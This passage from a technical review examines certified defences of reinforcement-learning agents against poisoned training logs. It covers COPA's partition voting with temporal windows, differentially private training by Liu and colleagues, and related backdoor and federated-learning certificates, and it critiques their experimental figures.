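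Wu and colleagues give an example with six subpolicies and two actions. In the latest state, three subpolicies vote for each action, and the first action wins the tie. Under PARL, one corrupted subpolicy can change the result, so the stable size is 0. In each of the six preceding states, at least five subpolicies preferred the first action, so it leads by 36 votes to 6 over all seven states (W = 7). Three subpolicies chose the first action every time, and corrupting them does the most damage because each could narrow the gap of 30 by 14. The first action still wins by 2 votes if two of them are corrupted, but a third would reverse the result, so the stable size is 2.

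A designer has to choose the window length W in advance, but the best length may vary during a game. Dynamic temporal partition aggregation (DPARL) chooses the length at every step. It computes the winning action's average vote lead per state for each length up to a maximum, then uses the length with the largest average.

With a maximum of eight states, DPARL uses all eight in the example, because the first action leads by 42 votes to 6, an average lead of 4.5 votes per state. If an attacker makes two subpolicies always choose the second action, this average falls to 0.5. But in the latest state alone, the second action now leads by 5 votes to 1, a lead of 4, so DPARL switches to a window of one state and takes the second action. Its stable size is only 1, because the attacker can influence the choice of window as well as the votes.

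Wu and colleagues designed the windows for *bottleneck states*, which they describe as important moments when the subpolicies disagree. One of their examples is a ball about to reach the paddle in Pong. *CROP* found almost the opposite for attacks on observations, since its Pong agent became harder to mislead as the ball approached. Both can be true, because disagreement among separately trained networks is different from a small gap between one network's Q-values. But COPA does not test Pong, so their Pong example is only a plausible guess.

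### Searching for the lowest reward

Wu and colleagues bound the total reward by adapting the tree search from *CROP*, replacing the per-step budget with the poisoning size K. The search adds a branch whenever K becomes large enough to make another action possible. In the example with 50 subpolicies, it would follow one action from that state up to K = 7, two from K = 8 to K = 12, and all three from K = 13. The bound has no statistical error because the method counts votes instead of estimating averages under noise.

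The search still needs a deterministic environment and a fixed starting state. For random environments, Wu and colleagues suggest, but do not test, repeating each action many times to find the likely next states, which would give a bound that holds with high probability.

The bound is most useful before the final training, when someone with a clean log can use it to find out how much later tampering could lower the agent's score. After training, anyone who has the agent can see its exact score by playing the game once, since the game is deterministic and always starts the same way.

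The search is also stricter than necessary because it treats each state separately, as if the attacker could corrupt a different set of subpolicies each time. A poisoner has to choose which trajectories to change before the game begins, so the same corrupted subpolicies vote in every state.

Suppose there are four subpolicies and two actions, and ties go to the first action. In one state, subpolicies A and B vote for the first action, while C and D vote for the second. In the next state, the votes are reversed. With a poisoning size of 1, an attacker can change the action in the first state by corrupting A or B, or in the second state by corrupting C or D, but cannot do both. The search still follows a game in which both actions change, so the PARL reward bound is valid but can be too low. Wu and colleagues list this bound as tight, but their proof covers only the set of possible actions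 in a single state.

### When is the certificate exact?

For single actions, no certificate that covers all training algorithms can be larger than those of PARL and TPARL. If the poisoning size exceeds the certified limit by one, there is always some algorithm and some poisoned log that change the action. The proof uses an algorithm that finds the most similar state in the log and copies the action with the highest reward there, so one trajectory with an enormous reward controls the subpolicy. A single fake trajectory may barely affect a DQN trained on thousands of them, so the agent could be much more robust than the certificate guarantees.

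TPARL is harder to analyse in the reward search. Wu and colleagues prove that finding its exact set of possible actions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For a chosen action to win, the same K corrupted subpolicies must weaken all its rivals enough. Each subpolicy supports only some rivals, so the attacker needs K subpolicies that together cover every rival. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete.

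The search avoids this problem by checking one rival at a time. It keeps an action if, for each rival, some group of K subpolicies would be enough to defeat that rival, even if the group differs between rivals. The search may therefore follow some impossible actions, which can lower the bound but not make it false. It is still an open question whether exact DPARL certificates can be computed efficiently, for either actions or rewards.

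Wu and colleagues see the NP-completeness as a sign that TPARL is robust, since an attacker who wants a particular action faces the same hard problem. This is not very reassuring, because an attacker who only wants to change the action can quickly find how to do so with the least poisoning, and a problem that is hard in general may be easy with 50 subpolicies and three or four actions.

### What the certificates covered

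Wu and colleagues tested voting on Freeway, Highway and Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained subpolicies with DQN and two related methods, QR-DQN and C51, which estimate the whole distribution of an action's future reward, not just its average. QR-DQN learns equally weighted values to represent the distribution, while C51 assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values.

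The table gives the results for DQN with 50 subpolicies, averaged over 20 runs of up to 1,000 steps for the Atari games and 30 for Highway. The certified size is the largest K for which an action is stable, averaged over all steps. (The published table leaves out the label for Breakout, but the order of the games makes it clear which figures are meant.)

| | One DQN, all data | PARL | TPARL, W = 4 | DPARL, at most 5 states |
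|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, score | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 | 11.90 |
| Freeway, certified size | none | 16.78 | 17.16 | 16.88 |
| Breakout, score | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 | 45.00 |
| Breakout, certified size | none | 2.07 | 1.92 | 1.55 |
| Highway, score | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 | 22.51 |
| Highway, certified size | none | 7.16 | 6.27 | 6.32 |

With 50 subpolicies voting, the certified size cannot exceed 25. The Freeway agents came fairly close to this limit, so their subpolicies must have agreed most of the time. In Breakout, the average action was certified against at most two fake trajectories, or one replacement, since a replacement counts as two changes. Using 30 subpolicies instead of 50 reduced the average certified size for PARL with DQN to 9.90 in Freeway, 1.08 in Breakout and 4.38 in Highway.

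Freeway's advantage may come partly from the game itself. The subpolicies may have learned to press "up" regardless of the traffic, as some of the smoothed Freeway agents did. They would then agree on every step and receive the largest possible certificates.

The averages only partly support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that QR-DQN and C51 give consistently better action certificates than DQN. C51 had higher averages than DQN throughout Breakout and Highway, such as 7.95 against 7.16 for PARL with 50 subpolicies in Highway. But QR-DQN had lower averages than DQN in five of the six Highway comparisons, and DQN had the highest averages in Freeway with 30 subpolicies.

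The reward certificates cover shorter games, with 400 steps of Freeway, 75 of Breakout and all 30 of Highway. Agents again withstood the most poisoning in Freeway, and 50 subpolicies did better than 30. However, without any poisoning, the PARL agent with 50 DQN subpolicies earned only 4 points in the Freeway test and 2 in the Breakout test, so the certificates for these games can distinguish only a few levels of performance. The same agent earned 28.31 in Highway, where the certificates can distinguish more levels.

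### What splitting the data costs

Splitting the data hardly reduced the score in Freeway and Highway. Most Freeway subpolicies learned more slowly than a network trained on all the data but ended at a similar level, and a few failed to learn. In Highway, the subpolicies learned about as fast as the network trained on all the data.

In Breakout, the average score was 97.60 for a single DQN and 60.25 under PARL, but this loss of 37 points could be partly chance. The single DQN's scores had a standard deviation of 117 over 20 runs, and the standard error of the difference is about 27 points. Wu and colleagues note that the voting agents were much more consistent.

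Voting takes much more computing time than using a single policy. Wu and colleagues trained every Atari subpolicy for as many steps as the network with all the data, so 50 subpolicies took about 50 times as much training. During play, all 50 networks have to run at every step. An episode of Freeway took 79 seconds with DPARL, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single DQN, and Breakout took 108 seconds instead of 2. Running 50 networks is still far less computation than averaging over 10,000 noisy copies of every observation, as *CROP* does.

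### Why windows suit Freeway

Windows raised the certified sizes in Freeway slightly. The largest gain with 50 subpolicies was for C51, from 16.82 under PARL to 17.61 under DPARL. The agent moves forward at most steps and stops only to avoid traffic, so votes from the last few states usually favour the correct action for the current state. Wu and colleagues also report that windows gave consistently better reward certificates for Freeway.

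In Breakout and Highway, the right action changes often, so counting votes from earlier steps makes the agent slow to react. The DQN agent in Highway changed its action at 56% of steps under PARL, 40% under DPARL and 26% under TPARL. Its score also fell, from 29.05 under PARL to 22.51 under DPARL and 13.43 under TPARL. In Breakout, a four-step window cut the score from 60.25 to 14.95, which is much too large a drop to be due to chance.

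The windows increased the average certified size only in Breakout with 30 subpolicies, where TPARL raised it slightly for DQN and C51. With 50 subpolicies, both window rules gave smaller certified sizes than PARL in Breakout and Highway for all three algorithms. DPARL avoided part of the loss in score by choosing shorter windows, which averaged between two and three states in all three games. But its reward certificates were sometimes worse than TPARL's. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because an attacker can manipulate DPARL's choice of window, or because its bound is looser.

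### How small a share of the data is covered?

The largest certified size for any single action was only about 0.02% of the Freeway log's 121,892 trajectories and 0.01% of the Breakout log's 209,049. Wu and colleagues compare this with Levine and Feizi's traffic sign classifier, whose median certificate covered 0.05% of its training images.

Covering a larger share of the log requires splitting it into smaller parts. The certificate cannot exceed half the number of voters, so covering 1% of the log would require parts that average no more than 50 trajectories. In the experiments, each Freeway subpolicy was trained on about 2,400. The algorithm would therefore have to learn the game from about 50 trajectories, and even then only a unanimous vote would have the full certificate.

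This limit may also apply to other defences. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a classifier needs at least n clean examples to learn a task, no defence can withstand much more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence for classifiers, provided the voters learn from as few examples as possible.

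A trajectory with one brightened pixel counts as fully poisoned, just like one the attacker has rewritten entirely, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who makes a tiny change to every trajectory. The guarantee also requires each corrupted record to affect only one voter. Liu and colleagues remove this requirement by adding noise during training, and they report that an agent can keep at least half of its performance with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA.

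## What does adding noise to training guarantee against poisoned data?

COPA limits the damage from a poisoned trajectory by using it to train only one of the voting policies. Liu and colleagues let every policy learn from the whole log, but they cap how much each record can change the network's weights and add noise larger than the cap. Their method comes from differential privacy, which Lecuyer and colleagues had used to certify image classifiers. The method gives a reward guarantee even for continuous actions and games of chance, which COPA's tree search cannot handle.

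### From private records to poisoned records

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease. Anyone who compares the counts from before and after a patient's admission learns whether she has it. The hospital can prevent this by adding enough random noise to each count that including or excluding one patient hardly changes the probability of publishing any given value.

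For a randomised algorithm M, (ε, δ) differential privacy means that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

If ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, an outcome with a 10% probability on one dataset has at most a 16.6% probability on the other.

Here the dataset is the training log, and the output is the trained network. A privacy attacker studies the network to learn whether the log contained a given record, while a poisoner plants a record to change the network. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* notes that both attacks fail if one record hardly affects the distribution of trained networks. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) had already extended randomised smoothing from test images to the training data of classifiers.

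The inequality also covers anything later computed from the network without using the log again. This includes an agent's total reward, even if the game involves chance or the actions are continuous.

A poisoner will usually change more than one record. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) applies to poisoning a standard rule under which changing K records multiplies ε by K and δ by (e^(Kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). If ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001 for one record, then changing 50 records gives ε = 0.5 and δ of about 0.000065. A certificate for K changes must use these larger values.

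### Changed transitions and changed trajectories

A *transition* is one step of a trajectory. An attacker who edits a finished log can alter only a few transitions. An attacker who interferes during recording can affect the rest of the trajectory, since a different action at step 10 leads to different states from step 11 onwards. Liu and colleagues count changed transitions when the attacker edits a finished log, and changed trajectories when the attacker interferes during recording. In both cases, adding, deleting or altering a record counts as one change.

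For transitions, they train with the sampled Gaussian mechanism, which repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random batch, including each transition with a small probability q.
2. For each transition in the batch, compute the gradient, which shows how to adjust the weights to reduce the training error.
3. If the gradient's norm exceeds a limit C, shrink it to C.
4. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation κC, and adjust the weights.

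The number κ is the noise multiplier. Without the third step, called clipping, a fake transition with an enormous reward could produce a gradient of any size. With clipping, it can move the sum by at most C, which the noise can mask. Random batches also help because most of them don't contain the fake. (The printed algorithm clips the gradient of the whole batch, but the accompanying text describes clipping for each record.)

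This isn't enough to protect against changed trajectories, because a trajectory in the Freeway log has about 2,000 transitions and each could change the weights. Liu and colleagues therefore adapt DP-FedAvg, a method for training one network on many users' data. For each trajectory in the batch, it trains a copy of the current network on that trajectory and clips the resulting change in the weights. It then averages the clipped changes and adds noise. The limit on a trajectory's influence is therefore the same however many of its transitions are false.

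They repeat the whole training 50 times with fresh noise, which gives 50 policies.

### A lower bound on the reward

Let J be the mean total reward of policies trained on the clean log, and J′ the mean after an attacker has made up to K changes. Suppose that total rewards lie between 0 and J_max, and that ε and δ hold for all K changes together. For every threshold t, the privacy inequality gives

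P(reward ≥ t after poisoning) ≥ e^(−ε) · (P(reward ≥ t without poisoning) − δ).

Adding up the probabilities over all thresholds gives the mean reward, as before, so

J′ ≥ e^(−ε) · (J − J_max · δ).

If J is 0.9 · J_max, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.001, then J′ is at least 0.607 × 0.899 · J_max, or about 0.55 · J_max.

The same ε and δ support a much better guarantee for this agent. The inequality also limits how much an attack can raise the probability of falling short of a threshold. The agent's average shortfall is 10% of J_max, so an attack can raise it to at most 1.65 × 10% + 0.1% = 16.6%, which leaves at least 83% of J_max. For ε = 0.5, this calculation gives a better guarantee than the first whenever J is above about 62% of J_max, but Liu and colleagues use only the first.

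They obtain their best results with Rényi differential privacy, which limits the Rényi divergence between the two distributions of trained networks. If the divergence of order β is at most ε, then

J′ ≥ e^(−ε) · J_max · (J/J_max)^(β/(β−1)).

With β = 10, ε = 0.5 and J = 0.9 · J_max, this gives 0.54 · J_max. Training adds noise many thousands of times, and the Rényi bounds for successive steps add up. One can compute the total for many values of β and keep the best certificate.

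In Freeway with κ = 1, the average action had a certified size of 128.1 transitions under the Rényi method but only 0.3 under the (ε, δ) method. Most of this gap must come from how ε and δ were computed, because the full curve of (ε, δ) pairs contains at least as much information as the Rényi bounds. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) computes the full curve numerically for classifiers. The best Rényi bound can be well below the exact value. If poisoning shifts the training noise by 0.3 standard deviations in total, the best Rényi bound for an agent with J = 0.9 · J_max is 0.75 · J_max, while the exact value is 0.84 · J_max.

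### The guarantee covers the training procedure, not one policy

J is an average over games and over the random noise in training. A guarantee of 0.55 · J_max would still hold if 45% of training runs on the poisoned log produced worthless policies and the rest produced perfect ones. A designer who trains and deploys a single policy therefore has no guarantee for it. COPA's certificate is stricter in this respect because it applies to the agent that will be deployed.

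To estimate J, Liu and colleagues have each of the 50 policies play 10 games. They then apply the DKW inequality to all 500 results, which gives a margin of 8.7% of J_max at 99.9% confidence. However, DKW requires independent results, and 10 games by the same policy are not independent samples of the training procedure, because one bad training run can produce a policy that loses all 10. A safe calculation would average each policy's games and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 50 averages. This gives a margin of 26%, so the published reward certificates are probably somewhat too high.

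### Certifying single actions

For discrete actions, the 50 policies vote at each state, as in COPA's basic rule. Let p₁ be the probability that a newly trained policy would choose the leading action, and p₂ the probability that it would choose the runner-up. Poisoning can lower p₁ to no less than e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ) and raise p₂ to no more than e^ε p₂ + δ. The leading action stays ahead as long as the first bound is larger than the second. A binary search finds the largest K for which this holds.

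Fifty policies give only a rough estimate of p₁. In Freeway, which has three actions, even if all fifty choose the same action, the lower bound on p₁ is about 0.85 at the 99.9% confidence level that Liu and colleagues use. With that bound and δ = 0.001, the action is stable for ε up to about 0.87. As in *CROP*, the certificate does not account for sampling error in the agent's own choice.

This certificate works only for discrete actions, because 50 policies would almost never choose exactly the same continuous action. The reward bound applies to both kinds because it doesn't refer to the actions.

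### What the noise cost and what it certified

Liu and colleagues ran experiments on Freeway and Breakout with DQN and C51. They also tested Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, using an offline training method called implicit Q-learning. Each log contained two million transitions. The table gives their DQN results, including their own run of COPA's basic voting rule with 50 subpolicies. The certified sizes were computed with the Rényi method and averaged over all steps.

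| Game and training | Clean reward | Certified transitions | Certified trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | none | none |
| Freeway, κ = 1 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
| Freeway, κ = 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway, κ = 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | none | 10.1 |
| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | none | none |
| Breakout, κ = 1 | 366.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout, κ = 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
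| Breakout, κ = 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | none | 6.6 |

In Freeway, the smallest amount of noise reduced the reward by 16%, and more noise reduced it little further. These agents, too, may mostly press "up", since their scores are below the 22 points that agents apparently ignoring the traffic earned in tests by Sun and colleagues. In Breakout, κ = 2 reduced the DQN agent's reward by 30% and the C51 agent's by 74%. The reward fell less in Half Cheetah, from 96.5 without noise to 83.4 at κ = 3. The transition and trajectory certificates need different training algorithms, but the paper's Atari table gives only one reward for each noise level, so it is unclear which algorithm the rewards describe.

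Liu and colleagues also attacked the Half Cheetah agents trained with κ = 2, which earned a mean reward of 87.0 when trained on a clean log. When the attacker reversed the sign of every reward in 10% of the trajectories, the mean reward fell to 68.5, compared with a certified minimum of 48.8. When the attacker did this to 20% of the trajectories, it fell to 61.0, compared with a certified minimum of 23.2. Replacing the rewards with random numbers did less damage. Neither attack was designed for this defence, so a stronger one could bring the reward closer to the certified minimum.

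### Comparing 7% with 0.008%

The 7% that Liu and colleagues report and the 0.008% for COPA are both percentages of trajectories, and both come from certificates that guarantee at least half of the agent's reward, but the logs used are very different.

| | Trajectories in the log | Certified share | Certified trajectories | Steps certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, Liu and colleagues | 976 | 7.17% | 70 | 2,000 |
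| Freeway, COPA | 121,892 | 0.008% | about 10 | 400 |
| Breakout, Liu and colleagues | 3,648 | 2.05% | 75 | 600 |
| Breakout, COPA | 209,049 | 0.0075% | about 16 | 75 |

In Freeway, the certified shares differ by a factor of about 900, but the certified numbers of trajectories differ by a factor of only 7. The rest of the gap arises because Wu and colleagues used a log with 125 times as many trajectories, and the number COPA certifies depends on the number of voters, not the length of the log. In Breakout, the shares differ by a factor of 270 and the numbers of trajectories by a factor of about 5.

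The papers also count replacements differently. COPA counts each replacement as two changes, so its size of 10 covers only five replacements. Liu and colleagues count each as one change, so their size of 70 should cover 70 replacements. However, their certificate covers only 35 if their calculation of ε allows only for additions and removals, as is common with this kind of noise. A replacement removes one clipped contribution and adds another, so it can move the sum by 2C instead of C.

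Even in the same units, the two certificates bound different quantities. COPA bounds the exact score of one agent in a short deterministic game from a fixed start. Liu and colleagues' bound covers full-length games with random events, but it holds only on average over games and training runs, and it has a small chance of being wrong.

The action certificates allow a fairer comparison, because Liu and colleagues ran COPA on their own logs. At a similar clean reward, their average certified size in Freeway was about six times COPA's (58.7 against 10.1 trajectories). In Breakout it was only 15% larger (7.6 against 6.6). Their claim of certified sizes "5 times larger" refers to the largest size at any step (66 against 13 in Freeway and 99 against 25 in Breakout). In Breakout, COPA had reached its limit for 50 voters, and more voters would raise that limit.

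The figure of "seven per cent of the data" also applies only to attacks on whole trajectories. Liu and colleagues report that, for the same guaranteed reward, the certificate for individual transitions covers about ten times as many changes. In Freeway, that is roughly 700 transitions, or 0.035% of the log. An attacker who altered one transition in each of the 976 trajectories would exceed both limits by changing 0.05% of the transitions.

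### Are the certified sizes too large?

If an attacker changes many records, several can land in the same batch and together move the sum by several times C. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* points out that an earlier defence for classifiers, by the same team as the agent defence, does not account for this growth. Liu and colleagues cite that earlier work for the inequality behind their certificates. It isn't clear whether they repeated the error, because they report neither the number of training steps nor the values of ε.

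The formula of Kumar and colleagues provides a rough check. During training, the poisoned records add a push to the Gaussian noise at every step. The push depends on the current weights, and therefore on the earlier noise, just as an adaptive adversary's perturbations do. The total push over T steps is again the square root of the sum of squares. On average, Kq of the K changed records land in each batch. When batches are small and the noise is large, the attack therefore shifts the noise by about

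K · q · √T / κ

standard deviations. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* reports that this kind of approximation worked well in its own experiments.

Liu and colleagues set q to give a batch size of 32. If that means 32 of the 976 Freeway trajectories, 70 poisoned trajectories contribute 2.3 to the average batch. Even at κ = 3, the largest multiplier they used, one training step shifts the noise by 0.77 standard deviations. After 100 steps, or about three passes through the log, the total is 7.7. The guaranteed reward is then practically zero, even for an agent with J = 0.9 · J_max.

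If the average batch instead held only one trajectory, such an agent could keep half its reward for three or four passes. The 7% claim could therefore be correct for a short training run with very small batches, but the published settings don't establish it.

The transition certificates are more plausible. A batch of 32 is a tiny share of two million transitions, and the largest certified sizes in Freeway could hold for about 100,000 training steps at κ = 1 and for more steps at higher noise. But if the training length stays the same, the certified size for an action with a unanimous vote should grow at least in proportion to κ. The largest size in Freeway rose only from 186 to 200 transitions as κ went from 2 to 3, for both DQN and C51.

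### Poisoning combined with attacks during play

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker both poisons the training data and perturbs the test input. One version combines partition voting with Gaussian noise on the input. Suppose that 100 classifiers vote on noisy copies of a picture and a label gets 90% of the votes. If the attacker corrupts 10 classifiers, then in the worst case all 10 had voted for this label, and it keeps 80 of the other 90 votes, a share of 8/9. If the attacker also perturbs the picture by half the noise scale, this share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(8/9) − 0.5), or 0.764. The label keeps at least 0.9 × 0.764 = 69% of all the votes and still wins.

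Another version adds noise to both the training data and the input. It handles additions and removals separately, which gives tighter certificates but means that a certificate for K changes requires K + 1 calculations. The designer must also train many models to estimate the vote. The experiments use two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and do not test agents.

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a different kind of poisoning for agents. In federated training, many participants improve a shared policy without pooling their data, and some of them may be malicious. The defence divides the participants into groups, and each group trains its own policy. In one example, six participants form three groups. A malicious participant spoils one group's policy, but the other two policies still outvote it.

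This is close to COPA, with participants in place of trajectories, but it also handles continuous actions. For these, the agent takes the geometric median of the proposed actions, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. If fewer than half of the policies are corrupt, the corrupt ones can move this point only a limited distance, whatever actions they propose. That distance depends on how closely the honest policies agree. Like the continuous-action certificates of Zhang and colleagues, this limits the change in a single action but not the loss of reward.
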